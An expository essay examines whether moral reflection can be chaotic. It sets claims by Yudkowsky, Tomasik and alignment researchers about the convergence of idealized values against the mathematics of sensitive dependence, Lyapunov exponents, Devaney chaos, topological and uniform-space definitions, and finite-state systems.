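# Can moral reflection be chaotic? Sensitive dependence and Lyapunov exponents for discrete value change

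## What does it mean to call moral reflection chaotic?

In moral reflection, people revise their views about what is right or worth wanting. They meet an argument or a hard case, notice that two of their convictions conflict, and give something up. Chaos theory is the mathematics of systems that follow fixed rules but are very hard to forecast, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) dates the modern subject from a 1963 paper by Edward Lorenz, who found this behaviour in a weather model. The popular example is a butterfly whose wingbeat in Argentina leads to a tornado in Texas three weeks later.

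The question of whether moral reflection is chaotic arises in a debate about idealized values, the values someone would hold after an improved process of learning and reflection. On one popular view in moral philosophy, a person's idealized values determine what she ought to value now. Similarly, some proposals for advanced AI would have the machine act on what people would want if they had thought about it properly. Both the view and the proposals require the improved process to have a reasonably definite outcome. If a trivial difference in a person's starting point, or in which book she reads first, determines the values she ends up with, there may be no single set of values she would hold on reflection, only many sets she might hold. Several writers have suggested that reflection is like this, and some of them have called it "chaotic", though they do not all mean the same thing by the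 word.

### How people have made the claim

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. He calls the result of such a process for a single person an extrapolated volition, and uses "spread" for cases where it becomes "unpredictable, intractable, or random". For example, you might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30% chance of wanting one. The variables behind that 30% may be quantum-random, deterministic but unknown, or too hard to compute, and spread covers all three. "Muddle" measures self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he did not. Yudkowsky writes that "spread and muddle both add to chaos", and he wants the AI to stop rather than guess when there is too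 much chaos.

Later he uses the word in its everyday sense: "Life is chaotic, small things have large effects." He concedes that the programmers' choices may have a huge effect on where humanity ends up, but says that a bird chirping at their window or a few lines spoken by an anime character may have one too.

More cautiously, one philosopher who has argued at length that idealization leaves a good deal open called the matter an empirical question, and guessed that individual deliberators are fairly sensitive to their initial conditions. Some online discussions of AI systems that reflect on their own values use "chaotic" differently. They contrast it with "regular" reflection, which resolves uncertainty about values in a way that converges and does not depend on the path, much as an ideal statistician reaches the same beliefs in whatever order the evidence arrives. Reflection is "chaotic"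 when an agent has picked up many rules, including rules about how to change rules, and finds the current set unsatisfactory. The rule it applies first helps determine which rules remain for it to apply next. On this account, even an agent that eventually reaches regular reflection starts out reflecting chaotically.

Brian Tomasik's essay *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) contains nearly every version of this idea. Tomasik criticizes reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone has adjusted her particular moral judgments and her general principles until they fit together. He objects that the outcome is "sensitive to initial inputs, perhaps heavily so". The order of the arguments may also matter, since people can give extra weight to what they hear first or last. He thinks there are many "absorbing states" where reflection could stop, and that studying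 philosophy would lead to different ones from studying biology or international relations. He compares the process to sledding on fresh snow, where later runs follow the first tracks, and to a leaf blowing along the sidewalk.

*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares 2022) reports a contrary hope that is common among researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They regularly say that it should not matter which of them does the job, because there should be "a path-independent attractor-well". An attractor is a state or set of states towards which many trajectories move and where they remain, like the bottom of a valley where balls released anywhere on the slopes come to rest. One reader replied that self-reflection has many attractors for almost all people, groups and societies, and that different starting points might lead to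 different ones. Another reader expected a lot of convergence on whether enslaving people is wrong and much less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, and held that only questions of the first kind need convergence. He cited the similarity of human brains and the convergence in moral views that has already happened.

### States, rules and distances

Comparing these claims requires some vocabulary from the mathematics of chaos. A state is everything about a reflecting person or system that determines what it does next. An update rule takes one state to the next, and a trajectory is the sequence of states the rule produces from a given start. The rule is deterministic if each state has exactly one successor.

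A value position is a describable moral outlook, such as a set of accepted judgments and principles, and it includes less than a state does. Two people may both oppose the death penalty, one because she read about a wrongful conviction last week and the other out of family habit. They hold the same position but are in different states, so the same argument may change one person's mind and not the other's. An observer who recorded only positions would see identical outlooks followed by different ones and might conclude that the change was random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such apparent randomness comes from the coarseness of the description and is compatible with a deterministic underlying rule.

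A model of moral reflection must also specify how to treat outside influences. For example, a person's own mind does not determine which book a friend will lend her next month. The model can include her surroundings in the state, which makes the state enormous though the rule may then be deterministic, or it can leave them out and treat the book as an outside event. Much loose talk of small causes and large effects fails to keep these two approaches separate.

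Chaos also requires some notion of closeness, usually a metric, which is a rule that assigns a distance to any two states. The distance must be zero only for identical states and must be the same in both directions. It must also obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly. On the number line, the distance between x and y is |x − y|.

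With a metric d and an update rule f in hand, Blanchard (2008), in *Topological Chaos*, gives the standard definition of sensitive dependence. Write fⁿ(x) for the state that x reaches after n steps. The system is sensitive if

there is a number η > 0 such that, for every state x and every ε > 0, there are a state y with d(x, y) < ε and a number of steps n with d(fⁿ(x), fⁿ(y)) ≥ η.

The order of the quantifiers matters. The threshold η is fixed first, for the whole system. For moral reflection, it would be some amount of disagreement that everyone regards as substantial. Then, for every starting outlook x and every distance ε, however small, some outlook within ε of x must eventually differ from x by at least η. This must hold for everybody, not just for one finely balanced person who could go either way.

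In other respects the definition is weak. It requires only one such neighbour and puts no limit on how long the separation takes. Two clocks that run at slightly different speeds satisfy it, if speed counts as part of the state, even though their hands drift apart by the same small amount each day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes this weak form from a strong form, in which almost all neighbours separate and the gap grows exponentially.

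### The doubling map

The simplest example of exponential growth is the doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, which takes a number from 0 up to but not including 1, doubles it, and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. Klages (2008), in *From Deterministic Chaos to Anomalous Diffusion*, divides each step into two operations. The doubling stretches the interval to twice its length, which drives nearby points apart. The subtraction cuts the stretched interval in the middle and lays the second half over the first, which keeps every point within the original interval.

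Take two starting points that differ by one ten-thousandth, 0.2 and 0.2001.

| Step | From 0.2 | From 0.2001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4002 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2016 | 0.0016 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.2256 | 0.0256 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 0.8048 | 0.2048 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.6096 | 0.4096 |
| 13 | 0.4 | 0.2192 | 0.1808 |

The two trajectories look almost the same for the first eight steps. By the twelfth, the gap between them has passed 0.4 and they show no visible relation. At the thirteenth, the gap shrinks because the cut falls between the two points. From then on, repeatedly doubling the original gap no longer indicates how far apart they are.

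While the gap is small, after n steps it is 2ⁿ, or e^(n ln 2), times the starting gap. The coefficient of n, ln 2 (about 0.69), is the map's Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which very small gaps grow. The exponent is negative when such gaps shrink. For example, the rule "halve the number" has the exponent −ln 2, and all its trajectories converge to zero.

Exponential growth limits how far anyone can extrapolate a mind, even from a very precise measurement of where it starts. If the starting gap is one billionth instead of one ten-thousandth, the measurement is a hundred thousand times more precise, but the gap still passes 0.4 after 29 steps instead of 12, a gain of only 17 steps.

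Most rules do not stretch evenly, and so the general definition takes an average. For a smooth rule on the number line, the slope at a point gives the factor by which the rule magnifies a very small gap there. Klages multiplies the slopes along a trajectory, using the chain rule, takes the logarithm and divides by the number of steps:

λ = lim (1/n) [ln|f′(x₀)| + ln|f′(x₁)| + … + ln|f′(xₙ₋₁)|], as n goes to infinity.

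He applies this to an uneven version of the doubling map. This version stretches distances by a factor of 1.5 on the first two-thirds of the interval and by 3 on the last third. A typical trajectory spends two-thirds of its time in the first region and one-third in the second, so the exponent is ⅔ ln 1.5 + ⅓ ln 3, or about 0.64.

The definition uses a derivative, an infinitely small gap and an unlimited number of steps, and each of these causes trouble outside simple models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lorenz's own model has regions where neighbouring trajectories draw together for as long as they stay there. Gaps of ordinary size may not change at the rate the exponent gives, and they stop growing once they are about as wide as the region the system can occupy. Klages notes that a positive exponent implies sensitive dependence, but that a system can also be sensitive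 without one. The two clocks are an example, because the gap between them grows too slowly to produce a positive exponent.

The doubling map also shows that how far apart two points move can depend on how distance is measured, even when the rule and the numbers stay the same. One step takes 0.4999 and 0.5001, which lie on either side of the cut, to 0.9998 and 0.0002. Measured along the interval, the new points are 0.9996 apart, almost its whole length. If the interval is bent into a circle so that its two ends meet, they are only 0.0004 apart, which is the usual doubling of their original distance.

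### When sensitivity amounts to chaos

People normally use "chaos" to mean deterministic, bounded, non-repeating behaviour with sensitive dependence. Sensitive dependence alone is not enough. If people's concern for animals doubled every year without limit, two people who started at slightly different levels would move apart exponentially, with a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, even though each person's concern would change in a simple way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same kind of rule, multiplication by a constant greater than 1, to show that a positive exponent is not sufficient for chaos.

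The most influential attempt to make this exact is Robert Devaney's definition of 1989, which has three conditions:

1. The system has sensitive dependence.
2. It is transitive: from any region of states, however small, some trajectory eventually enters any other region.
3. Its periodic points are dense, which means that arbitrarily close to every state there is one whose trajectory returns exactly to its start.

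The doubling map meets all three conditions if we treat the interval as a circle, which makes the map continuous. Any small stretch of the circle doubles in length at each step until it covers the whole circle, so the map is transitive. In the table, 0.2 is a periodic point that goes to 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and back to 0.2. Any whole number divided by 2ⁿ − 1 also returns to its starting point after n steps, and these fractions get as close together as we like as n grows, so periodic points are dense. Critics of Devaney have found it odd that a definition of disorder requires so many orderly trajectories. Blanchard recounts that Banks and colleagues found the first condition, sensitivity, to be redundant because transitivity and dense periodic points already imply it. That result requires an infinite set of states.

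Blanchard holds that "there is no definition of chaos and there will not be any". He finds that the mathematical literature uses the word for positive Lyapunov exponents, sensitivity, Devaney's conditions and several other properties that do not coincide. One of these is Li–Yorke chaos, in which a large family of trajectories repeatedly come arbitrarily close to one another and then separate. He says that physicists offer such a property as an opinion about what chaos is, and mathematicians then treat it as a label.

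Devaney's second condition is very demanding when applied to ethics. Reflection that starts near any moral outlook would sometimes have to lead close to any other, for example from near Kant's to near Nietzsche's. This is impossible if reflection has a stable equilibrium that draws in every outlook near it, because trajectories that start nearby never leave to visit the rest. So the claim that moral reflection ends in one of several stable equilibria contradicts the claim that the whole process is chaotic in Devaney's sense, although the two can sound alike.

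### Four properties under one word

Much of the confusion comes from the use of "chaotic" for properties that can each occur without the others.

| Property | What has to be true | A moral example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive dependence | However close two starts are, some such pair ends up far apart | Two people who differ by a hair in the weight they give to promises think through the same cases and come to disagree about most of ethics |
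| Path dependence | The endpoint depends on the order of steps or events | A student who reads the egoist before the altruist becomes an egoist, and with the books reversed an altruist |
| Several attractors | Different starts settle in different lasting places | One person settles as a utilitarian and another as a Catholic, and more thought moves neither |
| Plain unpredictability | An observer cannot say what will happen | Nobody can tell whether a friend will be vegetarian next year, because it depends on whom she sits beside at dinner |

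Path dependence can occur without differences growing. Take the two operations "halve" and "add one". Starting from 3, halving first gives 2.5 and adding first gives 2, so the order matters. But starting from 3.01 gives 2.505 or 2.005, so in either order the initial difference of 0.01 shrinks to 0.005. The doubling map is highly sensitive to its starting value without being path dependent, because it has only one operation and so no order to vary.

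A system with several attractors may be sensitive to small differences only at the boundary between them. For example, if a number between −1 and 1 is repeatedly replaced by its cube root, it climbs towards 1 if it is positive and falls towards −1 if it is negative. So 0.00001 and −0.00001 finish at opposite ends, but 0.3 and 0.3001 both approach 1 and draw closer together. The system is delicate only at zero, so it fails the definition of sensitive dependence, which has to hold at every state. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré's example of a cone balanced on its tip fails for the same reason. The slightest nudge decides which way the cone falls, but it has only one unstable position. A person torn exactly between two faiths may be like the cone, but that doesn't show that the great majority, who are not torn, are as sensitive.

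A single attractor does not guarantee agreement. The attractor in Lorenz's model has two wings, and trajectories that start close together on it soon end up on different wings. Similarly, people could all end up within one family of decent outlooks but keep moving around inside it and never hold the same outlook at the same time. For reflection to produce one answer, the attractor has to be a fixed point, meaning an outlook that further reflection does not change.

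Unpredictability is the loosest of the four, because it describes an observer as much as a process. It can come from noise, meaning chance influences during the process that can make identical starts end differently, or from the observer's ignorance of the state or the rule. Someone who tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to give to charity is unpredictable, but not because a small difference has grown into a large one. Sensitive dependence does produce unpredictability when combined with ignorance. As Blanchard points out, however close the known state is to the true one, nobody can guarantee a long-run forecast more precise than η. But a failed forecast is poor evidence of chaos until someone has ruled out noise such as the coin toss.

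### What each author has asserted

By these distinctions, Yudkowsky's "chaos" is mostly unpredictability. Spread lumps together noise, ignorance and limits on computation, while muddle is inconsistency, a separate property. High spread would therefore not indicate sensitive dependence, since a coin toss would produce as much spread as the doubling map. This treatment is reasonable for his purpose, because a machine that has to act on a forecast will have trouble if the forecast is bad, whatever the cause, and Yudkowsky himself calls the quantities ad hoc.

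His remark about the bird does concern small causes. It resembles another of Poincaré's examples, in which a roofer drops a tile and kills a man walking to work, who would have lived had he set out slightly earlier or later. Many people think this case has nothing to do with chaos, because it is a single accident and neighbouring starting points have no general tendency to separate. Yudkowsky comes closer to describing how differences grow when he says that uncertainty about what kind of person to become may affect "hundreds or millions of other decisions". But that difference is fundamental from the start, and he adds that the wish to be better can also reduce spread. He takes no position on attractors, saying that different starting definitions of volition may lead to different self-consistent endpoints or to essentially the same one.

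The distinction between regular and chaotic reflection is about path dependence. A chaotic agent gets different results under different conditions or when its rules are applied in a different order, but the distinction does not require those conditions to be nearly alike. An agent whose rules rewrite its other rules might well be sensitive in the strict sense too, but showing this would take a separate argument.

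Tomasik asserts that moral reflection has many resting places and thinks it almost inevitable that different permutations of the material would give different results. Most of the inputs he has in mind are large, such as psychedelic mushrooms, sweeping sermons, or training in biology instead of philosophy, although his phrase about sensitivity to initial inputs sounds like the strict notion of chaos. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay also mentions small influences, such as tiredness and yesterday's film, which he says shift a person's outlook from moment to moment, but he does not say that these shifts grow. His observation that moral views harden by the late twenties suggests that a late disturbance should fade, while an early one persists without necessarily growing. He also warns that many of his speculations are just-so stories until more evidence comes in.

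The philosopher's guess about initial conditions is the closest of these to a claim of sensitive dependence. It is still ambiguous, because starting points also matter wherever there are several attractors, and a guess about how much they matter leaves open whether very close starting points diverge.

If the hope that Soares reports is right, moral reflection has neither path dependence nor multiple attractors. If reflection also comes to rest at the bottom of the well, it has no sensitive dependence either, because differences between trajectories must eventually shrink to nothing. The reader who objected claimed that there are several attractors, and one can fully accept his objection while believing that almost everyone's reflection is stable against small changes.

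Nobody in this exchange has claimed that moral reflection has a positive Lyapunov exponent or meets anything like Devaney's conditions. To do so, they would first need a way to measure how far apart two outlooks are, and none of them has proposed one.

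## Does sensitive dependence need a distance between value positions?

The standard definition of sensitive dependence uses a metric to express two conditions: that two starting states are close, and that their trajectories later separate. Nobody has an agreed way to measure how far a Kantian is from a utilitarian, but the concept may still apply to them because something weaker than a distance can express both conditions.

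The weakest candidate is a topology. It specifies the neighbourhoods of each state, the sets that contain everything sufficiently near it, but assigns no numerical distances. A set is open if it is a neighbourhood of each of its members. Every metric determines a topology, and many different metrics can determine the same one. Mathematicians call these metrics compatible with that topology. Two compatible metrics may give different distances between every pair of distinct states, but the same sequences of states converge to the same limits under both.

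### Sensitivity from two conditions that mention no distance

Of Devaney's three conditions for chaos, only sensitivity is defined using a distance. The other two, transitivity and dense periodic points, are purely topological, meaning that they can be stated using only open sets. Banks, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *On Devaney's Definition of Chaos*, proved that these two conditions imply sensitivity for any continuous rule. (A rule is continuous if states that are near enough to each other have successors that are near each other.) Miller (2019), in *Devaney's chaos and eventual sensitivity*, recalls that the result was quite surprising because people had considered sensitivity the main ingredient.

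The proof starts with two periodic trajectories that have no state in common. Let D be the smallest distance between them. By the triangle inequality, every state x is at least D/2 away from every state on one of these trajectories, which we call Q. Because periodic points are dense, any neighbourhood of x contains a state p, very near x, that returns to its start every m steps. Because the rule is transitive, the neighbourhood also contains a state y whose trajectory eventually comes close enough to Q to follow it for the next m steps. At some moment during those m steps, p is back at its start, near x, while y is near Q and far from x. The trajectory from x cannot be close to both at that moment, and Banks and colleagues show that it is more than D/8 away from at least one of them.

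The doubling map on the circle fixes 0 and swaps 1/3 and 2/3. These two loops are 1/3 apart, so the theorem guarantees a separation of 1/24. The actual separation is larger, because any nonzero gap below 1/4 doubles at each step until it reaches at least 1/4.

The size of D depends on the metric, but a rule that meets the two topological conditions has a positive D, and is therefore sensitive, under every metric that gives the same open sets. Taylor (2013), in *Chaos in Topological Spaces*, combines the two conditions into a single one that does not involve distance, namely that any two open sets share a periodic trajectory.

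Probably no one could use the theorem to show that moral reflection is sensitive. Transitivity is already a very demanding condition, and dense periodic points may be even harder to satisfy, because a person's state includes her memories. Someone who gives up vegetarianism and later returns to it remembers having tried the alternative, so she holds her old position again without being in her old state. If people remember their changes of mind, their reflection has few periodic trajectories or none. Still, the theorem establishes that sensitivity can follow from premises that contain no distances.

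### Standards of closeness without numbers

A topology alone doesn't quite support the usual definition, because sensitivity requires one threshold η for the whole space. To use the same threshold everywhere, we need to compare how close two states are in one part of the space with how close two states are in another. A topology doesn't allow this comparison because it describes nearness around each state separately.

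A uniform structure, which André Weil introduced in 1937, provides the comparison without numbers. It is a collection of standards of closeness, which mathematicians call entourages. Each standard U is a set of pairs of states, namely the pairs close enough to meet it. Every state paired with itself meets every standard, and reversing the pairs in a standard gives another standard. The pairs that meet both of two standards form a standard, and so does any set of pairs that contains a standard. The last rule, which replaces the triangle inequality, is that for every standard U there is a stricter standard V such that if x and y meet V, and y and z meet V, then x and z meet U.

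Ceccherini-Silberstein and Coornaert (2011), in *Sensitivity and Devaney's Chaos in Uniform Spaces*, define sensitivity in these terms. For a single rule f applied repeatedly, their definition becomes:

there is a standard U such that, for every state x and every neighbourhood N of x, there are a state y in N and a number of steps n with (fⁿ(x), fⁿ(y)) not in U.

A moral outlook can be described by its answers to an endless list of yes-or-no questions. Each finite set of questions gives a standard, which two outlooks meet if they agree on every question in the set. Reflection is sensitive if there is some fixed finite set, perhaps ten central questions, such that for any outlook and any finite number of questions, even a million, some second outlook agrees with the first on all million now but will later disagree with it on at least one of the ten. This claim is clear enough to be true or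 false without anyone having to say how much a disagreement about euthanasia counts compared with one about lying.

On this description of outlooks, a rule is continuous if tomorrow's answer to any given question depends on only finitely many of today's answers. Here too, a continuous rule allows jumps, such as a person's answer flipping from yes to no overnight.

The uniform definition also covers cases where no metric is available. If the list of questions is uncountable (too long to number 1, 2, 3 and so on), no metric produces these neighbourhoods. Taylor constructs a chaotic rule on a space of this kind and proves the theorem of Banks and colleagues for uniform spaces. *Devaney chaos, Li-Yorke chaos, and multi-dimensional Li-Yorke chaos for topological dynamics* (Dai and Tang, 2017) extends the theorem to processes that run in continuous time or cannot run backwards.

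### Overlapping regions

Good and Macías (2018), in *What is Topological about Topological Dynamics?*, give a definition that uses open sets and nothing else. It relies on a finite open cover, which is a finite collection of open regions, usually overlapping, that together contain every state. A rule is sensitive in this sense if

there is a finite open cover such that, for every state x and every open set V containing x, there are a state y in V and a number of steps n for which no region of the cover contains both fⁿ(x) and fⁿ(y).

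We can picture a dozen broad moral camps, with borderline thinkers who belong to two or three of them. Sensitivity means that every position has neighbours, however close, that will eventually share no camp with it. The camps need to overlap because, if they met at sharp borders, two almost identical people on either side of a border would already count as separated. In the doubling map, five arcs of length 0.24 cover the circle with some overlap. Nearby points eventually move at least a quarter of the circle apart, which is too far to share an arc, so the map is sensitive by this test too.

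Good and Macías's final condition is that each region contains at most one of the two later states. Wang (2020), in *Equicontinuity, shadowing and distality in general topological spaces*, noticed that a rule that sends everything to one place meets this condition, because the two later states are then a single state. Wang responds by forbidding covers that include the whole space as a region. The problem remains, because a single state still counts only once in any region. Requiring that no region contain both later states removes it.

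*Auslander-Yorke Dichotomy and Its Generalizations for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems* (2025) extends the open-cover definition to systems whose rule can change at each step. This is useful for a model of reflection that treats books and conversations as outside events, because each event can have its own rule. The paper also defines stronger versions of sensitive dependence based on when separations happen. One requires separations to recur with no gap longer than some fixed number of steps, and another requires arbitrarily long unbroken runs of them. With these versions, one can distinguish brief disagreements from lasting ones without measuring how large they are.

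### A rule that is sensitive under only some metrics

Suppose two people both give human interests a weight of 1, and give animal interests weights x and y that double every year. The rule is x → 2x on the positive numbers. We can measure their disagreement by the difference |x − y|, or by the difference of logarithms |ln x − ln y|, which depends only on the ratio of the weights. We can also use the difference between the shares of their total concern that go to animals, |x/(1 + x) − y/(1 + y)|. All three metrics have the same open sets.

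| Year | Weights | Ordinary difference | Difference of logarithms | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 32 and 32.32 | 0.32 | 0.00995 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 1,024 and 1,034.24 | 10.24 | 0.00995 | 0.00001 |

The rule is sensitive under ordinary distance, because any gap doubles every year. Under the logarithmic distance, every gap stays the same, because doubling a number adds ln 2 to its logarithm. Banks and colleagues use this pair of metrics, on the numbers above 1, to show that sensitivity is not in general a topological property. The two people converge if we measure the distance between their shares of concern, because both end up giving nearly all their concern to animals.

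All three measures are legitimate. Someone who expects each unit of concern to produce a donation might care about the ordinary difference, while someone who wants to know what trade-offs the two people would accept between one animal and another cause might care about the ratio. But "their values are diverging" is true on the first measure and false on the other two.

The uniform definition does not resolve the disagreement, because each of the three metrics determines a different uniform structure. Under the open-cover definition, the rule is sensitive whichever metric we use, because all three give the same open sets. To show this, we can bend the fractional parts of numbers into a circle, cover the circle with three overlapping arcs of length 0.4, and put two weights in the same region if their fractional parts lie in the same arc. For any x, let y be x + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is as close to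 x as we like if n is large. After n years the two weights differ by exactly one half, so their fractional parts are on opposite sides of the circle and no region contains both. But this cover also groups the weights 1.3 and 1,000.3 together, which has no moral significance, so the result is not a good reason to think the two people's values are diverging.

### Why compactness removes the disagreement

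Whether doubling shows sensitive dependence can vary with the metric because the positive numbers have no upper limit. This cannot happen in a compact metric space, because every infinite sequence of states has a subsequence that converges to a state in the space.

On a compact space, a rule that is sensitive under one metric d is also sensitive under any compatible metric d′. This is because for every positive threshold η there is a positive threshold η′ such that states at least η apart under d are at least η′ apart under d′. Otherwise, there would be pairs of states at least η apart under d whose distances under d′ shrink towards zero. By compactness, some of these pairs would converge to a limiting pair. Its two states would be zero apart under d′, and therefore identical, but still at least η apart under d, which is a contradiction. Banks and colleagues give essentially this argument.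 It fails for the positive numbers because the pairs (1, 2), (10, 11), (100, 101) and so on are all 1 apart, while the differences of their logarithms shrink to zero, and the pairs do not converge to anything.

Good and Macías prove that the metric, uniform and open-cover definitions of sensitive dependence agree on a compact metric space. Only one uniform structure fits the topology of such a space, so the neighbourhoods determine the standards of closeness. A metric gives a cover by open balls of radius η/2, one around every state. Finitely many of these balls cover the space because it is compact, and two states at least η apart never share one.

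The space of answers to a list of yes-or-no questions is compact, however long the list. If we describe outlooks by such answers, and agreeing on more and more questions means getting closer, we can ask whether reflection is sensitive without choosing weights for the questions. If the description also includes quantities with no upper limit, such as how many chickens are worth one human, the space is not compact and the choice of metric still matters.

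### One process with several exponents

Even on a compact space, Lyapunov exponents can depend on the choice of distance. Suppose the positions are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, which could stand for a person's verdicts on an endless series of cases, and each step deletes the first entry. Let n be the number of entries two sequences share before they first differ, and let the distance between them be a⁻ⁿ, where a is any number above 1. Each step reduces n by one and so multiplies the distance by a, which makes the exponent ln a. This is about 0.69 when a = 2 and 1.10 when a = 3.

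The distance 1/(1 + n) is also a metric on these sequences and gives the same open sets. Here is what happens under each metric to two sequences that first differ at the eleventh entry.

| Steps taken | n | 2⁻ⁿ | 3⁻ⁿ | 1/(1 + n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.000017 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.0041 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The process is sensitive under all three metrics, because any two different sequences eventually reach a distance of 1. But under 1/(1 + n) the exponent is zero. After k steps the distance has grown by a factor of (1 + n)/(1 + n − k), which for any fixed k approaches 1 as n increases and the initial distance shrinks to zero. The average growth rate over the n steps from n agreements to none is ln(1 + n)/n, which also approaches zero. It is 0.24 when n is 10 and 0.007 when n is 1,000. The distance 2^(−n²) makes the exponent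 infinite.

In this example, the number a sets how steeply the observer discounts disagreements about later cases. As time passes, a disagreement about a later case becomes one about the present case, and the discount disappears. The exponent ln a is the observer's discount rate and contains no information about the person.

The same freedom exists outside sequence spaces. The square root of any metric is also a metric with the same open sets, and using it halves every Lyapunov exponent. For example, the exponent of the doubling map is ln 2 under ordinary distance and (ln 2)/2 under its square root. On a compact space, distances that are small under one of these metrics are also small under the other, but the ratios between distances can change, and a Lyapunov exponent is an average of the logarithms of these ratios.

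### Would any reasonable metric do?

Someone might object that distances like 1/(1 + n) are tricks, and that all reasonable metrics would give the same exponent. There is a good case for this in physics. *Chaos in Classical D0-Brane Mechanics* (2015), a paper on a model from string theory, proves that exponents on a compact smooth space do not depend on the choice of Riemannian metric. A Riemannian metric assigns a length to every infinitely small displacement and measures longer distances by adding these up. *A convex optimization approach to the Lyapunov exponents* (2023) likewise states that the Riemannian metric affects the amount of stretching in a given number of steps but not its long-run exponential rate.

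If distances under d′ always lie between half and three times those under d, the growth measured over n steps can differ between the two metrics by at most a factor of 6. The average rate then differs by at most (ln 6)/n, which is 0.018 after 100 steps and approaches zero as n grows. Any two Riemannian metrics on a compact space are related by constant factors like these. *Lyapunov, metric and flag spectra* (2009) proves a similar result without assuming smoothness, for the rate at which trajectories approach a set, and *Exponential Decay of Expansive Constants* (2011) does so for a rate that describes how trajectories separate.

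The reply therefore succeeds if all reasonable metrics on outlooks stay within constant factors of one another, but there is little reason to think they do. The results about Riemannian metrics require a smooth space, where a state can move by an infinitely small amount, and a person who switches from accepting a judgment to rejecting it doesn't move that way. The distances 2⁻ⁿ and 3⁻ⁿ both look reasonable, since each reduces the weight of later or less important questions by a constant proportion, but their ratio, (3/2)ⁿ, grows without limit.

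Mathematicians who work without smoothness often choose the metric to suit the rule. Good and Macías report a theorem about rules on compact spaces under which every state has a predecessor and any two different states eventually separate by some fixed amount. The theorem gives every such rule a compatible metric in which small distances grow by at least a fixed factor at each step. *Lyapunov exponents for expansive homeomorphisms* (2017) selects an adapted metric of this kind before computing exponents. This is a legitimate way to study a rule, but a positive exponent may then come from the choice of metric, so it would be weak evidence that a person's values are diverging quickly in any sense she cares about.

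The reply is stronger if the question is only whether reflection is sensitive. On a compact space, all metrics that induce the same topology agree about that, so we need not choose one. But people may disagree about which outlooks are near each other. "Never lie" and "never lie except to save a life" give the same answer in almost every situation, so they are close together if distance is based on answers to a list of questions. A Kantian might regard them as far apart, because only the first makes the prohibition absolute. Metrics that reflect these two views may induce different topologies, and then compactness does not guarantee that they agree about sensitivity.

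### What a claim of divergence has to supply

The claim that values diverge under reflection has no definite content until someone specifies which outlooks count as near which. For example, if every outlook counts as near only to itself, no rule of reflection is sensitive, because no outlook has neighbours that could move away from it (every outlook is isolated, as in any finite metric space). If the space of outlooks is not compact, they must also specify what counts as far apart, using a morally meaningful standard or set of regions.

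A numerical rate of separation requires a metric and an argument for it. The argument has to justify using distances of 2⁻ⁿ rather than 3⁻ⁿ, for example, because that choice changes the exponent. It need not establish exact distances, since multiplying them all by a constant leaves the exponent the same. One option is to define the distance between two outlooks as the proportion of a person's actual decisions that would come out differently under them. Some people will reject this because it treats outlooks as identical if they never lead to different decisions, but the resulting rate would at least describe something in the person's life.

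Topological entropy is an exponential rate that requires no metric. Blanchard defines it using open covers, and it measures how fast the number of distinguishable histories grows as they get longer. For the sequences of 0s and 1s, it is ln 2 under every metric discussed above, because there are 2ⁿ possible beginnings of length n. It describes how many courses reflection could take, but it doesn't measure how quickly two people who start close together come to disagree.

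## Can a system with finitely many value positions be chaotic?

Surveys and formal models usually record a moral outlook as one of a finite number of options. For example, twenty yes-or-no judgments allow 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. If a reflecting system's current combination alone determines its next one, the system cannot be chaotic in the strict sense. Two short proofs show that it cannot have sensitive dependence and that it must eventually repeat itself.

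### Isolated states

Sensitive dependence requires every state to have other states arbitrarily close to it, so a system with finitely many states cannot have it. A finite metric space has only finitely many distances between different states, so one of them is the smallest. If ε is smaller than that distance, the only state within ε of x is x itself, and under a deterministic rule x never separates from itself. For lists of twenty judgments, the natural metric is Hamming distance, the number of entries on which two lists differ, and the smallest distance between different lists is 1.

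The same reasoning applies to some infinite systems. A state is isolated if it has a neighbourhood that contains no other state. A single isolated state rules out sensitivity, because the definition must hold at every state. Ceccherini-Silberstein and Coornaert note that a uniform space (one with standards of closeness instead of distances) has no isolated states if some process on it is sensitive. If the space is also Hausdorff, meaning that any two different states have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, it must be infinite.

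The Hausdorff condition matters here because it is easy to break by accident. Suppose that vegetarians and meat-eaters can each be settled or wavering, which gives four states. Settled people stay as they are, while a wavering person switches diet and is settled from then on. If the distance between states is 0 for the same diet and 1 for different diets, every state has a neighbour at distance 0 that will be at distance 1 after one step. The system then satisfies the formula for sensitive dependence, even though nothing changes after that step. The formula holds only because this distance leaves out whether a person is settled or wavering, which affects what they do next. A true metric gives different states a positive distance, and under any such metric the system is not sensitive.

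### Every trajectory ends in a cycle

The second proof uses the number of states rather than the distance between them. If a system has N states, the first N + 1 entries of any trajectory must include some state twice. A deterministic rule gives that state the same successor both times, so the trajectory repeats the same cycle of states forever. The cycle may consist of one state, in which case the system has come to rest.

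Mungan and Witten (2019), in *Cyclic annealing as an iterated random map*, represent such a rule as a diagram with one arrow leading out of each state. The diagram splits into separate components, each with exactly one cycle and branching trees of states that lead into it. Two trajectories that reach the same state at the same step are identical from then on, and two that start in different components never meet.

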